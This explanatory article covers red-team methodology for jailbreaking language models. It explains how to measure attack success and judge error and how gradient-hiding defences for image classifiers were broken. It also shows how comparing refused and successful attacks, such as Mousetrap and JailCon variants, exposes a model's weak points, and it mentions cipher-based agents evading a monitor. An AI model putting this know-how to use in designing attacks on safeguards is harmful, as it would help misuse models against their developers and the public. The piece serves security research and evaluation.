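# Designing New Adversarial Attacks from the Failure Patterns of Robust AI Models

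## What does it mean for a model to resist an attack, and how is that measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text, and some of what they learn would help a person build a weapon or run a fraud. Developers therefore add safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A response that declines is called a refusal. Many developers also add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. Some people attack both defenses to misuse the model, while red teams attack them on behalf of the model's owner to find weaknesses before others do.

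A model is robust if it resists most of the attacks tried on it, whether through its training or added safeguards. Attacks on such a model leave a record of what it refused, how it refused, and which attempts came close. This record is called the failure pattern, and a red team can use it to design the next attack.

Two kinds of attack matter most here. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce content it was safety-trained to refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a jailbreak as a transformation in their survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"). The attacker rewrites a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and submits the new version. The jailbreak succeeds if the answer fulfils the original request.

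In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's task. The attack can succeed only in part. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) cite WASP, a test of web agents with one score for agents that stray from the user's task and another for attacks that achieve the attacker's whole aim.

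How much an attacker learns from a failed attempt depends on access:

- **Weights and gradients.** The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. An attacker who has them can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output. This is white-box access.
- **Output probabilities.** Some services keep the weights private but return the probability the model gave to each piece of its answer. An attacker can then see that a refusal has become less likely, even though the model still refused.
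- **Text only.** The attacker sees the answer and nothing else, so two refusals in the same words look identical.

Xu and colleagues group attacks that use gradients with attacks that use probabilities, and say this class is popular because its feedback is informative. But most of the published attacks they list need only text.

### Failed attacks and near misses

In this field, "failure" can mean either that a model complied with a harmful request or that an attack failed because the model refused. Failure patterns consist of failed attacks, so for a robust model they are mostly long lists of refusals.

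Some failed attacks come closer to succeeding than others. A model may open with a refusal and then supply part of what the attacker asked for, or sound cooperative but stay too vague to be useful. A yes-or-no verdict does not record these near misses. Maple and colleagues, who built their benchmark for the industry consortium MLCommons, score each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how far it would help someone carry out the act. A clear refusal scores 0 on both. An answer that condemns the act but gives usable instructions scores 0 for acceptance and 2 for help. General background that anyone could look up scores 1 for help. An attack designer would want to know which attempts moved a model from 0 to 1, but the benchmark finally reduces each pair of scores to "violating" or "not violating".

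A refusal can also mean several things. Maple and colleagues put 264 harmful prompts to eight models, first plainly and then inside known jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, but the share fell for three of the models. Those three may be robust, but they may also have failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks, regardless of what they asked for. The difference matters because a model that reacts to the look of known jailbreaks may have no defence against one that looks different.

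### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which can be calculated per attempt or per request. The ASR per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. The ASR per request is the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once. The two can differ widely. If a tester tries 50 requests 100 times each, and each request gets through exactly once, the ASR is 1% per attempt but 100% per request.

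If each try of an attack succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For example, if a model has a 99% chance of resisting each try, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Published comparisons have mixed the two forms. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that reported 89% success for a new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an established rival. The new attack was scored on the best of 392 answers per request, and the rival on a single answer. With 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success, so the comparison cannot show which attack is better. The team also sent harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each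 at a highly random sampling setting, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but plain repetition evidently belongs in any test as a baseline.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found the same effect at a default setting. With one answer per request, Llama 2 complied with none of 50 unaltered harmful requests. With 100 answers each, an AI judge counted successes on 50% of the requests, and an informal manual check found about 42%. The team hypothesizes that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out, but the evidence comes from one small, old model.

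The formula can mislead because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. An average of 1% per attempt could mean that every request has a 1% chance, or that one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do. In the second case, the ASR per request is still 1% after 100 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they made a model's sampling more random. The average success per attempt stayed near 20% over most of the range, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose, because more requests had moved from practically no chance to a small one. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't true of attacks that learn from earlier refusals, so testers have to measure the success of those attacks at each number of tries.

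### Why robust models are the hardest to measure

Measuring a low attack success rate takes many trials. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. As noted above, a 1% rate is enough for a patient attacker.

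Errors in judging distort the results more. With thousands of answers, another AI model usually judges whether each attempt succeeded. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts on a robust model succeed. The judge recognises all 10 but also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 failures, or about 20. The measured attack success rate (ASR) is then 3% instead of 1%, and two thirds of the reported successes are false.

A 2% error would be good by current standards. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on long multi-step jailbreaks, compares its own judge's verdicts with human labels on 279 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 9.6% of the harmless answers and missed 14.8% of the harmful ones. Its overall rate still looked excellent, with 119 violations against the human annotators' 122, because 15 false alarms nearly cancelled 18 misses. That balance depends on how common real successes are. With these error rates, the judge overstates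 any true ASR below about 39% and understates any above it. On a robust model with a true rate of 1%, it would report about 10%.

Better judges report fewer false successes, but they still report some. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common judges on the same human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into sub-questions and checks the answer against each. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attempts as successes in one dataset and 3.9% in another that contained no outright refusals. At the lower rate, the example above would produce about 39 false successes and at most 10 real ones. On the dataset without refusals, the JailbreakBench judge agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, yet more than a third of the successes it reported were false. Real successes made up 22% of that dataset. They would be much rarer on a robust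 model, so a larger share of the reported successes would be false unless the judge made fewer mistakes there.

Repeated tries make judge errors matter more, because a single wrong verdict can mark the whole request as broken. The table applies the formula for repeated tries to an attack that works 1% of the time, and then to a judge with a 2% error rate scoring a model that always resists.

| Tries per request | Chance that a 1% attack works at least once | Chance that a judge with a 2% error reports a success on a model that never complies |
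|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | 87% |

The last column is an illustration because it assumes that a judge's errors are independent from one try to the next, which may not be true of real judges. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a judge tested on single answers also needs to be tested under the procedure that will use it, including picking the best answer from many.

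A judge can also make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. Its errors lower the measured success rate to 46% for one model and raise it to 60% for the other. They also cite a team whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe answers for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Robust models may well have more such habits, so testers should measure a judge's error on the model under test.

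These errors distort the failure patterns that attack designers work from. An attack program that uses the judge's verdict as feedback will pursue false successes and drop attempts that nearly worked. When the judge flags only 30 attempts in 1,000, a person can check all 30 for false successes, but the real successes that the judge missed remain hidden among the other 970.

### How far judges and metrics disagree

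Xu and colleagues tested seven judges on 300 answers labelled by three human experts, and compared the ASR each judge reported with the ASR from the experts' labels. A panel of several AI agents came within 0.34 percentage points. Two models trained specially for judging, JailJudge and LlamaGuard, were off by 8.00 and 8.33 points, and a general model that answered yes or no was off by 11.66. For a robust model, an error of eight points can be larger than the true ASR. Typical mistakes came from surface cues, such as an answer that opens with "sure", and from harmful content inside fiction. The panel was the most accurate of these judges, but LlamaGuard ran 47 times faster and used an eighteenth of the text.

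Even the panel's 0.34 points deserve some caution, because the measure compares totals and false alarms can cancel out misses, as they did for the judge in *ATTCK-R*. The panel's F1 score of 0.99 is better evidence that it works, because F1 penalises both kinds of mistake.

Cruder judges can reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small models. One attack translated each request into a language with little training data. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases gave it a success rate of 96.0%, the highest of the eight. An AI judge that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing gave it 2.7%, the lowest. In one sample of 50 answers, 31 merely translated the request back into English. No judge was consistently the strictest, though. A third judge, trained on human preferences, counted no successes for an attack based on nested fiction,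 while the AI judge counted 56 in 150. Those answers have no human labels, so we can't tell which judge was right.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as success. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce the published success rates of some attacks, partly because earlier researchers had used different thresholds. Some counted a jailbreak as successful if the model did not explicitly refuse. Others required a real attempt at an answer, or an answer that achieved the harmful aim.

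ASR also leaves out a good deal, yet 20 of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues reviewed measured attacks by nothing else. In their own tests on ten models, two attacks called LLM-Adaptive and CodeAttacker had similar average success rates, 58% and 55%. On the one model where the team measured cost, LLM-Adaptive used about 500 times as much text. (How success rates vary from model to model is a matter for the study of refused attacks.)

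They also scored stability, meaning how consistent an attack's results are over repeated trials. ReNeLLM, which has a language model rewrite each request, had the highest average success rate, 66.6%, and the worst stability. The stability score is a standard deviation, and the published values match what ten yes-or-no outcomes would give. Such a score is highest, meaning least stable, when an attack works half the time. It falls to zero when the attack always works or always fails, so an attack that never works against a robust model would be rated perfectly stable. ReNeLLM's poor score is therefore roughly what one would expect from its success rate.

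### What a successful jailbreak is worth

A model can comply and still give a bad answer. Many jailbreaks hide the request in ciphers or elaborate role-play, and the extra work of handling these may make the model worse at solving the underlying problem. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. If it were large, a rare success against a robust model would matter less, because the attacker would get little useful help.

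In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, measured the jailbreak tax, which is the performance a model loses when it is jailbroken. They asked models harmless biology questions, both plainly and through 28 jailbreaks, and compared the accuracy of the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost 33.1% of its performance on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had the most room to reason before answering. So more capable models, whose answers would be the most dangerous, lose the least performance.

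The losses behind this average were uneven. On four of the five question sets, the strongest model lost about five percentage points of accuracy or less. On the fifth, a set of long problems about cloning DNA, its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. Across all the models, accuracy fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on questions that needed recall. Longer jailbreaks also reduced accuracy more, which fits the idea that the jailbreak text competes with the problem for the model's capacity, though Zhu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

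Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current filters, so these figures measure the quality of the answers, not how often an attacker would obtain them. One jailbreak, an automated search fitted to the filters and called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past them, depending on the model, and reduced performance by less than 5%. The team advises developers not to count on a jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe to release.

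Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as a research agent, using tools and delegating parts of the job to other agents. Under nine of the jailbreaks, its score fell by 40% on average, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on single questions. But the jailbreaks were only roughly adapted to this setting. Agents told to work entirely in cipher kept slipping back into plain text, where a monitor would have caught them. A more skilled attacker might lose less performance.

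## Where did the idea of designing an attack around a defence come from?

Researchers first learned to design attacks from earlier failures while working on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into fixed classes such as "cat" or "truck". By 2013 they knew that changes too small for a person to notice could make such a network answer wrongly. They proposed many defences, and stronger attacks soon broke most of them. The main studies date from 2017 to 2021 and used networks that were tiny by today's standards. But those researchers had to learn to tell a robust model from one that had only been tested with weak attacks, and red teams now face the same problem with language models.

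### Adversarial examples and the gradient attack

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adversarial example as an image that looks like an ordinary one but is misclassified. To make "looks like" precise, researchers usually set a limit on how far any pixel may change. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a common limit is 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 levels in a digital image. In their conference slides, Athalye and colleagues also give a broader definition, which covers any input made specifically to fool a network. They called the broader definition correct but hard to formalise, and the narrower one incomplete but easy to formalise. Most researchers used the narrower one, which let them test every attack and defence under the same rule.

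The standard attack uses the classifier's loss, a number that rises as the answer gets worse. A white-box attacker follows its gradient, which shows for each pixel whether more or less brightness would raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then repeats one update:

x_next = Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) )

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient, "sign" keeps only its direction for each pixel, and α is the step size. Π pulls back any pixel that has moved past the limit. The tester reports the share of images that the classifier still gets right after the attack.

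### How a defence can hide the gradient

A defence can stop this attack by removing the adversarial examples near each image, or by spoiling the gradient that leads to them while leaving the examples in place. Athalye and colleagues call the second effect obfuscated gradients.

As a simple example, suppose a picture has a single pixel. A defence rounds the pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth, and the classifier then computes a score of 2 × (rounded brightness) − 1.1. A negative score means "cat" and a positive one means "dog". The pixel starts at 0.52, which rounds to 0.5 and scores −0.1, so the classifier answers "cat". The attacker wants the answer to be "dog" and may change the brightness by up to 0.05.

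By the chain rule, the gradient of the score is 2 times the slope of the rounding step. Rounding is flat everywhere except at the jumps, so its slope at 0.52 is zero. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged however many steps it takes. A tester who looks only at the result would record the classifier as robust.

Rounding changes the brightness only slightly, though, so a straight line with a slope of 1 is a fair substitute for the staircase. The attacker keeps the real rounding when computing the score and uses the line only when computing the gradient. The gradient is now 2 × 1 = 2, which says "brighter". With steps of 0.02, the attack goes as follows:

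| Step | Brightness | After rounding | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.5 | −0.1 | cat |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 | −0.1 | cat |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | +0.1 | dog |

The attack succeeds with a change of 0.04. Without rounding, the score would also have changed sign at 0.55, so the defence gave this picture no protection.

A black-box attacker could have succeeded without the trick. The scores at 0.47 and 0.57 are −0.1 and +0.1, and dividing the difference of 0.2 by the distance of 0.1 gives a slope of 2. An attacker who sees only the model's scores can therefore do better than one who relies on its gradient.

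### The warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient attack has failed for reasons of its own.

| What the tester sees | What it implies |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps | The longer attack has probably got stuck |
| Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks | The gradient is misleading, since a white-box attacker has all the information a black-box attacker has and more |
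| An attack with no limit on distortion succeeds less than 100% of the time | The attack is faulty, since without a limit it could replace the whole picture |
| Random changes turn up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed | Adversarial examples exist within the limit, but the gradient does not lead to them |
| A looser limit brings no more success | The attack is not using the extra room |

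In all five signs, an attack that should be at least as strong as another does worse, or an attack does no better when given more freedom. The attack is then at fault, so its failure is poor evidence that the classifier is robust. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the signs do not catch every case, so their absence is little proof that an attack is sound.

A defence called thermometer encoding shows how a tester can use signs of failure to design an attack. It turned each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer, and its designers combined it with adversarial training. They reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. But their own black-box test, which used adversarial examples made for another model, reduced accuracy to 67%. The black-box attack did better with less information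 about the model, which suggested that the defence was spoiling the gradient used by the white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth version when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%.

### A remedy for each kind of hidden gradient

Athalye and colleagues say a defence has shattered gradients when one of its steps has no usable slope or numerical errors corrupt the slope. Their remedy, which they call backward pass differentiable approximation, uses a smooth substitute for that step. The substitute only has to behave roughly like the original.

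Stochastic gradients come from defences that alter the image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. One such defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had considered it computationally impossible to attack over many more of the random choices. An attack using the averaged gradient reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

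The gradient can also vanish or explode when a defence runs a long loop of calculations, because the gradient shrinks or grows at every stage on its way back. To avoid this, the attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, so the loop can be left out of the calculation. This worked less well in practice. The loop in a defence called Defense-GAN did not leave such images quite unchanged, so the team fell back on a smooth substitute and succeeded 45% of the time.

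The team applied these remedies to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were reported to be robust to white-box attacks, but without mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The team reduced accuracy to 9% or less for six of these and to 55% for the seventh, Defense-GAN. (One of the six was designed to detect adversarial examples, and its creators hadn't offered it as a defence.) The other two defences used adversarial training, and the team could not reduce their accuracy below the level their designers had reported.

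### Thirteen defences and no common recipe

After 2018, most people who proposed a defence also tested it with an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined 13 newer defences from leading conferences and got past all of them, though nearly all had come with adaptive tests. They needed no new techniques. For each defence, they read the paper and the code, guessed why the original attack might have failed, tried the simplest attack that would test the guess, and revised it after each failure.

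Some guesses were mundane, such as Tramèr and colleagues' suspicion that the attacks used to test one defence had stopped too early. The defence trained several networks to disagree with each other, and its designers reported 48% accuracy after attacks of only 10 steps. Larger steps alone lowered accuracy to 26%, and running for 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Three repetitions from different starting points lowered it to 7%. For the remaining images, Tramèr and colleagues switched to an attack that starts from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and works back towards the original. Repeating this attack lowered accuracy to zero.

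Another defence's designers reported nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel could change by 0.5. That was a warning sign, because an attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same grey square, so no classifier could do better than guessing. The code contained a chain of exponentials and logarithms that ruined the gradient through numerical error. The attacking team removed the faulty steps and added some routine improvements, such as aiming at each wrong class in turn, and accuracy at the usual limit fell from 57% to under 5%.

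The most instructive case is a detector that added random noise to each image and rejected the image if the network's scores shifted too much. Existing attacks had failed against it in two opposite ways. PGD produced images that made the network abnormally confident, while attacks that looked for the smallest possible change produced images so close to the boundary between two classes that a little noise could push them back across it. A successful image would therefore need ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. To produce one, Tramèr and colleagues took a real picture from another class and altered the input until the network's scores matched that picture's. Once they also averaged over the noise, the attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the images, despite its reported detection rate of 71.4%.

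A defence can still keep some of its accuracy after an attack gets past it. One defence, built from adversarially trained detectors, fell from 30% to 11% accuracy in one version and from 55% to 37% in another.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single recipe would have been enough to break all 13 defences. They argue this partly from an informal "no-free-lunch" principle, which holds that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Rounding, for example, can stop plain PGD without making a model robust. Their cases also support the conclusion. The most common of their six attack themes, attacking the whole defence including its preparatory steps, applied to only seven of the 13. AutoAttack's makers had run their automated suite on four of the same defences, and on two of them it only partly succeeded, while the hand-built attacks succeeded completely.

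The stronger claim, that adaptive attacks can never be automated, is based on the tools of 2020, before AI agents could attempt such work. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) soon automated part of the job by turning the warning signs into six checks that a program can run, each with a suggested fix. One check detects zero gradients, another tests whether the loss was still improving when the attack stopped, and a third detects whether the attack found an adversarial example and then discarded it. The versions of PGD in the four most-used software libraries had this last fault, returning the final image even if an earlier one had already fooled the classifier.

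Attacks repaired in this way reduced the accuracy of seven defences from reported values between 32% and 95% to 9% or less. But two of the six fixes require a person to redesign the attack's objective, which Pintor and colleagues say is hard to automate. A stronger attack may also exist even when none of the checks detects a problem.

### Why adversarial training held up better

None of the checks fired on the adversarially trained model that Pintor and colleagues included for comparison, and it kept 48% accuracy. The method comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the aim of training as a contest:

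min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for any change within the limit. The inner part is the attacker's search for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer part is the defender's choice of weights that keep this worst loss low. In practice, the program runs PGD on each batch of training images against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to classify the altered images correctly. It runs PGD again on the next batch against the updated weights, so the network cannot succeed by memorising a fixed set of attacks.

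The attack used during training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with a one-step attack and a generous limit on how much each image could change, the network learned to handle the narrow set of images that attack produced but had no resistance to PGD. To check whether PGD was missing much, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were nearly the same every time. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do no better, which fit their tests but was not proven.

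In their CIFAR-10 results, accuracy also falls as the attacker gains knowledge or takes more steps, with none of the reversals that point to a hidden gradient. Accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 64.2% under PGD examples generated on a separately trained copy of the network, 56.1% under a one-step white-box attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

Later defences that added adversarial training to a gradient-hiding trick often did worse than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for Mądry's method in the same study. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another combined defence from a reported 50% to 0.16%. If the trick stops the training attack from working, the network isn't trained on the examples it needs to learn from. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study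 of 12 language-model defences, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude from research on image models that only training that optimises the attack inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used there.

Training for robustness lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images to almost eight points below the 95.2% it reached after ordinary training. When trained for robustness, networks that were too small gave every image the same label. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory", and eight years later Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still described robustness to small image changes as largely unsolved.

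### What is different about language models

Both halves of Mądry's contest are harder to set up for text. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they could a pixel's brightness. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and following a gradient may lead to a point between tokens that matches no text. The attacker then has to use a nearby token instead, which can change the model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known gradient attack makes about a quarter of a million queries to tune a single short string. The objective is also less clear, because no formula measures harm. These attacks often maximise a stand-in, such as the probability that the answer opens with agreement.

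The limit on the attacker disappears too. Rando and colleagues attribute this to how failure is defined. Changing a photograph of a cat into one of a dog does not count as an attack on a classifier, because "dog" is then the right answer, so researchers needed a rule to ensure that the picture still showed a cat. A language model should never give certain harmful answers, whatever the input, so an attacker can use any text. Defenders therefore have no defined set of changes to train against. Rando and colleagues concede that researchers could invent an artificial limit, such as a prefix of fixed length, and favour studying such narrow problems when the aim is scientific understanding. The objection is that real attackers would ignore the limit.

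As a result, some of the old warning signs lose their meaning. Two of the five depend on a limit that the tester can loosen or remove. A third is that black-box attacks beat white-box ones. This is unsurprising for text, where gradient attacks are often weak even when no defence hides the gradient, so it isn't enough to show that a defence is hiding it.

The biggest practical change from image models to language models is that people now supply most of the ideas for attacks. On images, a short program that needed little computation could break defences far more reliably than any person. With language models, the field has returned to what Nasr and colleagues describe as the normal state of computer security, in which people use tools but think of most attacks themselves. On a selected part of their tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant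 succeeded in each case. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, since more than 500 people took part in the competition and a single success by any of them counted. Still, they found attacks that the search had missed, so the search's failures in those cases were not evidence of a robust model.

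## What do the attacks a robust model refuses reveal about its weak points?

A tester learns little from one refusal, because the attack may have been weak. If the model refuses twenty attacks but complies with two, the tester can look for what those two have that the others lack. This comparison requires a table of many attacks, all run in the same way on the same models. Such tables used to be slow to build, because each jailbreak paper uses its own requests, models and judge, and engineers had to rebuild every attack by hand, often weeks or months after publication.

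### Rebuilding published attacks

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) automated the job with three AI agents. A planner reads the paper and writes a specification of the attack. A coder turns the specification into a program that fits a shared test framework. An auditor then compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it, and sends it back until nothing is missing or altered or a fixed number of rounds is reached. The process took an average of 28.2 minutes per attack.

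The team tested each copy under the conditions of its original paper. Across 30 attacks, the copies' success rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published rates. That average makes the copies look more accurate than they are, because results that were too high cancel those that were too low. Ignoring the sign, the average gap was 5.7 points, and single attacks ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 above. The system also gave an extra round of repair to copies that fell more than ten points short, but not to copies that overshot, which pushes the average up.

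A refusal in the table can therefore come from a faulty copy of the attack. The team rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper and the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. Eight of the 30 attacks had no usable code. Of the 30 checks, 28 used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and a copy that works on those models could still fail on another for a trivial reason, such as message formatting.

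Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same harmful requests and GPT-4o as the only judge. A single judge can be wrong by several points, so small differences in the table mean little, but many of the differences are large.

### Reading one model's row

| Model | Average ASR | Lowest | Highest | Attacks at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% | 0 of 30 |
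| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.13% | 0% | 82% | 15 of 30 |

The average is the success rate to expect from an attack picked at random from the 30. An attacker with the same list would use the best one, so the highest figure in the row is closer to the real risk. GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, looks by far the safest of the ten on average, and only five attacks succeeded at least 20% of the time against it. But Mousetrap succeeded 82% of the time and RTS-Attack 51.1%. These two attacks account for almost half of the sum of the model's 30 success rates, and without them its average would be 5.0%.

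The zeros in this row are informative because each of the 30 attacks succeeded at least 41.6% of the time on the model in its own paper. Something about GPT-OSS-120B stops 15 of them completely, and a red team would want to know why the same thing doesn't stop Mousetrap.

Fang and colleagues give every attack a search label, for how it finds a prompt that works, and a carrier label, for how it packages the request. An attack can search by trying many random variants or by revising one prompt after each refusal. It may package the request inside a story (a contextual wrapper), as code or another structured document (a formal wrapper), or in disguised text (obfuscation). Mousetrap uses obfuscation, and RTS-Attack uses a contextual wrapper. The team suggests that both get through because they hide the intent from defences built for direct requests.

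Hidden intent is too broad an explanation, because the other attacks that use obfuscation hide it too. Eleven of the 30 attacks use obfuscation. Only five attacks of any kind reached 20%, and at least seven of the ten obfuscation attacks besides Mousetrap stayed below it. A useful hypothesis has to name something that Mousetrap has and similar attacks that the model refuses lack. JailCon-CIT is a good comparison, because it has the same search and carrier labels as Mousetrap but never succeeded against this model. One candidate is reasoning, since Mousetrap was designed to attack models that work through a problem before they answer, and GPT-OSS-120B is one of these. A red team could hold the attack fixed, vary how much the model reasons, and see whether the success rate changes. Any hypothesis would need new tests like this, because anyone who searches 30 results for a pattern will probably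 find one.

GPT-5.1 has a different weak point. Formal wrappers succeeded against it 65.2% of the time on average, compared with 26.0% for obfuscation. On GPT-OSS-120B, formal wrappers succeeded only 2.1% of the time. Fang and colleagues suggest that these attacks work better on commercial assistants because developers train those models to handle code and structured documents reliably. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

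The average for an attack family can mislead, just as the average for a whole model can. The two attacks that succeeded most often against GPT-5.1, at 94% and 90%, are both variants of JailCon, which belongs to the obfuscation family. If the family average weights all attacks equally, the other nine obfuscation attacks succeeded only about 11% of the time. A tester who looked only at family averages would focus on formal wrappers and miss the two attacks that nearly always work.

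A designer can learn much less from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Every attack broke it at least half the time, so a successful attack can't be compared with a similar one that the model reliably refused. The method works best on models that resist most attacks. Newer models have since superseded all three in the table, so the results are more useful as examples of the method than as guides to what works today.

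### Does feedback help?

Attacks that revise their prompt after each refusal were the most successful search family over all ten models, at 60.3%. One would expect this, because they use the failure pattern directly, while repeated sampling tries variants at random. On GPT-4, refinement succeeded 71.5% of the time and sampling 45.0%, but on GPT-5.1, refinement succeeded 26.8% of the time and sampling 50.9%. Fang and colleagues infer that feedback helps more on some models than on others, depending on how much their refusals reveal.

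The inference is reasonable, but the GPT-5.1 figures are weak evidence for it. Only five of the 30 attacks use repeated sampling, and two of these are the JailCon variants. Assuming equal weights again, the other three average 23.5%, slightly less than the attacks that use feedback. The attacks also differ in how they package the request, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. A cleaner test would run one attack with and without feedback and give both versions the same number of tries.

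### Refusals by newer models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three much newer Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The study, done at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests across 55 topics. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

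| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (adaptive) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative refinement (adaptive, run on part of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The static attacks, which change every request in a fixed way, rarely succeeded. The table gives their success rate per attempt, and they had six attempts per request, so it isn't directly comparable to the tree search rate. But even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 fell on different requests, static obfuscation would have broken only 1.0% of the requests, compared with 8.5% for tree search. The adaptive and persuasion families together produced 94% of the confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 97% of those against Fable 5.

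Franco's conclusion that obfuscation alone is no longer a viable attack on frontier models goes too far, because the evidence covers only six well-known transformations and two models. Mousetrap is also an obfuscation attack, and it did very well against GPT-OSS-120B, which refused nearly every other attack, though GPT-OSS-120B is weaker than those two models.

It's also unclear how much adaptation helped the adaptive attacks. Tree search ran for up to three steps, and against both Fable models more than half of its successes came at the first step, when the attacker has had little or no feedback. Persuasion uses no feedback. Much of what still works against these models may therefore depend more on a good first framing of the request than on learning from refusals.

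The persuasion row shows how quickly a weak point can return. Fable 5 refused almost everything in this family, but the attacks succeeded about 18 times as often against its successor, Fable 5.1. Part of the difference may be due to the attacker, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker should also have helped tree search, where the increase was much smaller, but that comparison is weakened by a change in the scoring model that guided the search. Rerunning the Fable 5 tests with the newer attacker would show how much of the difference is due to the attacker, but nobody has done this.

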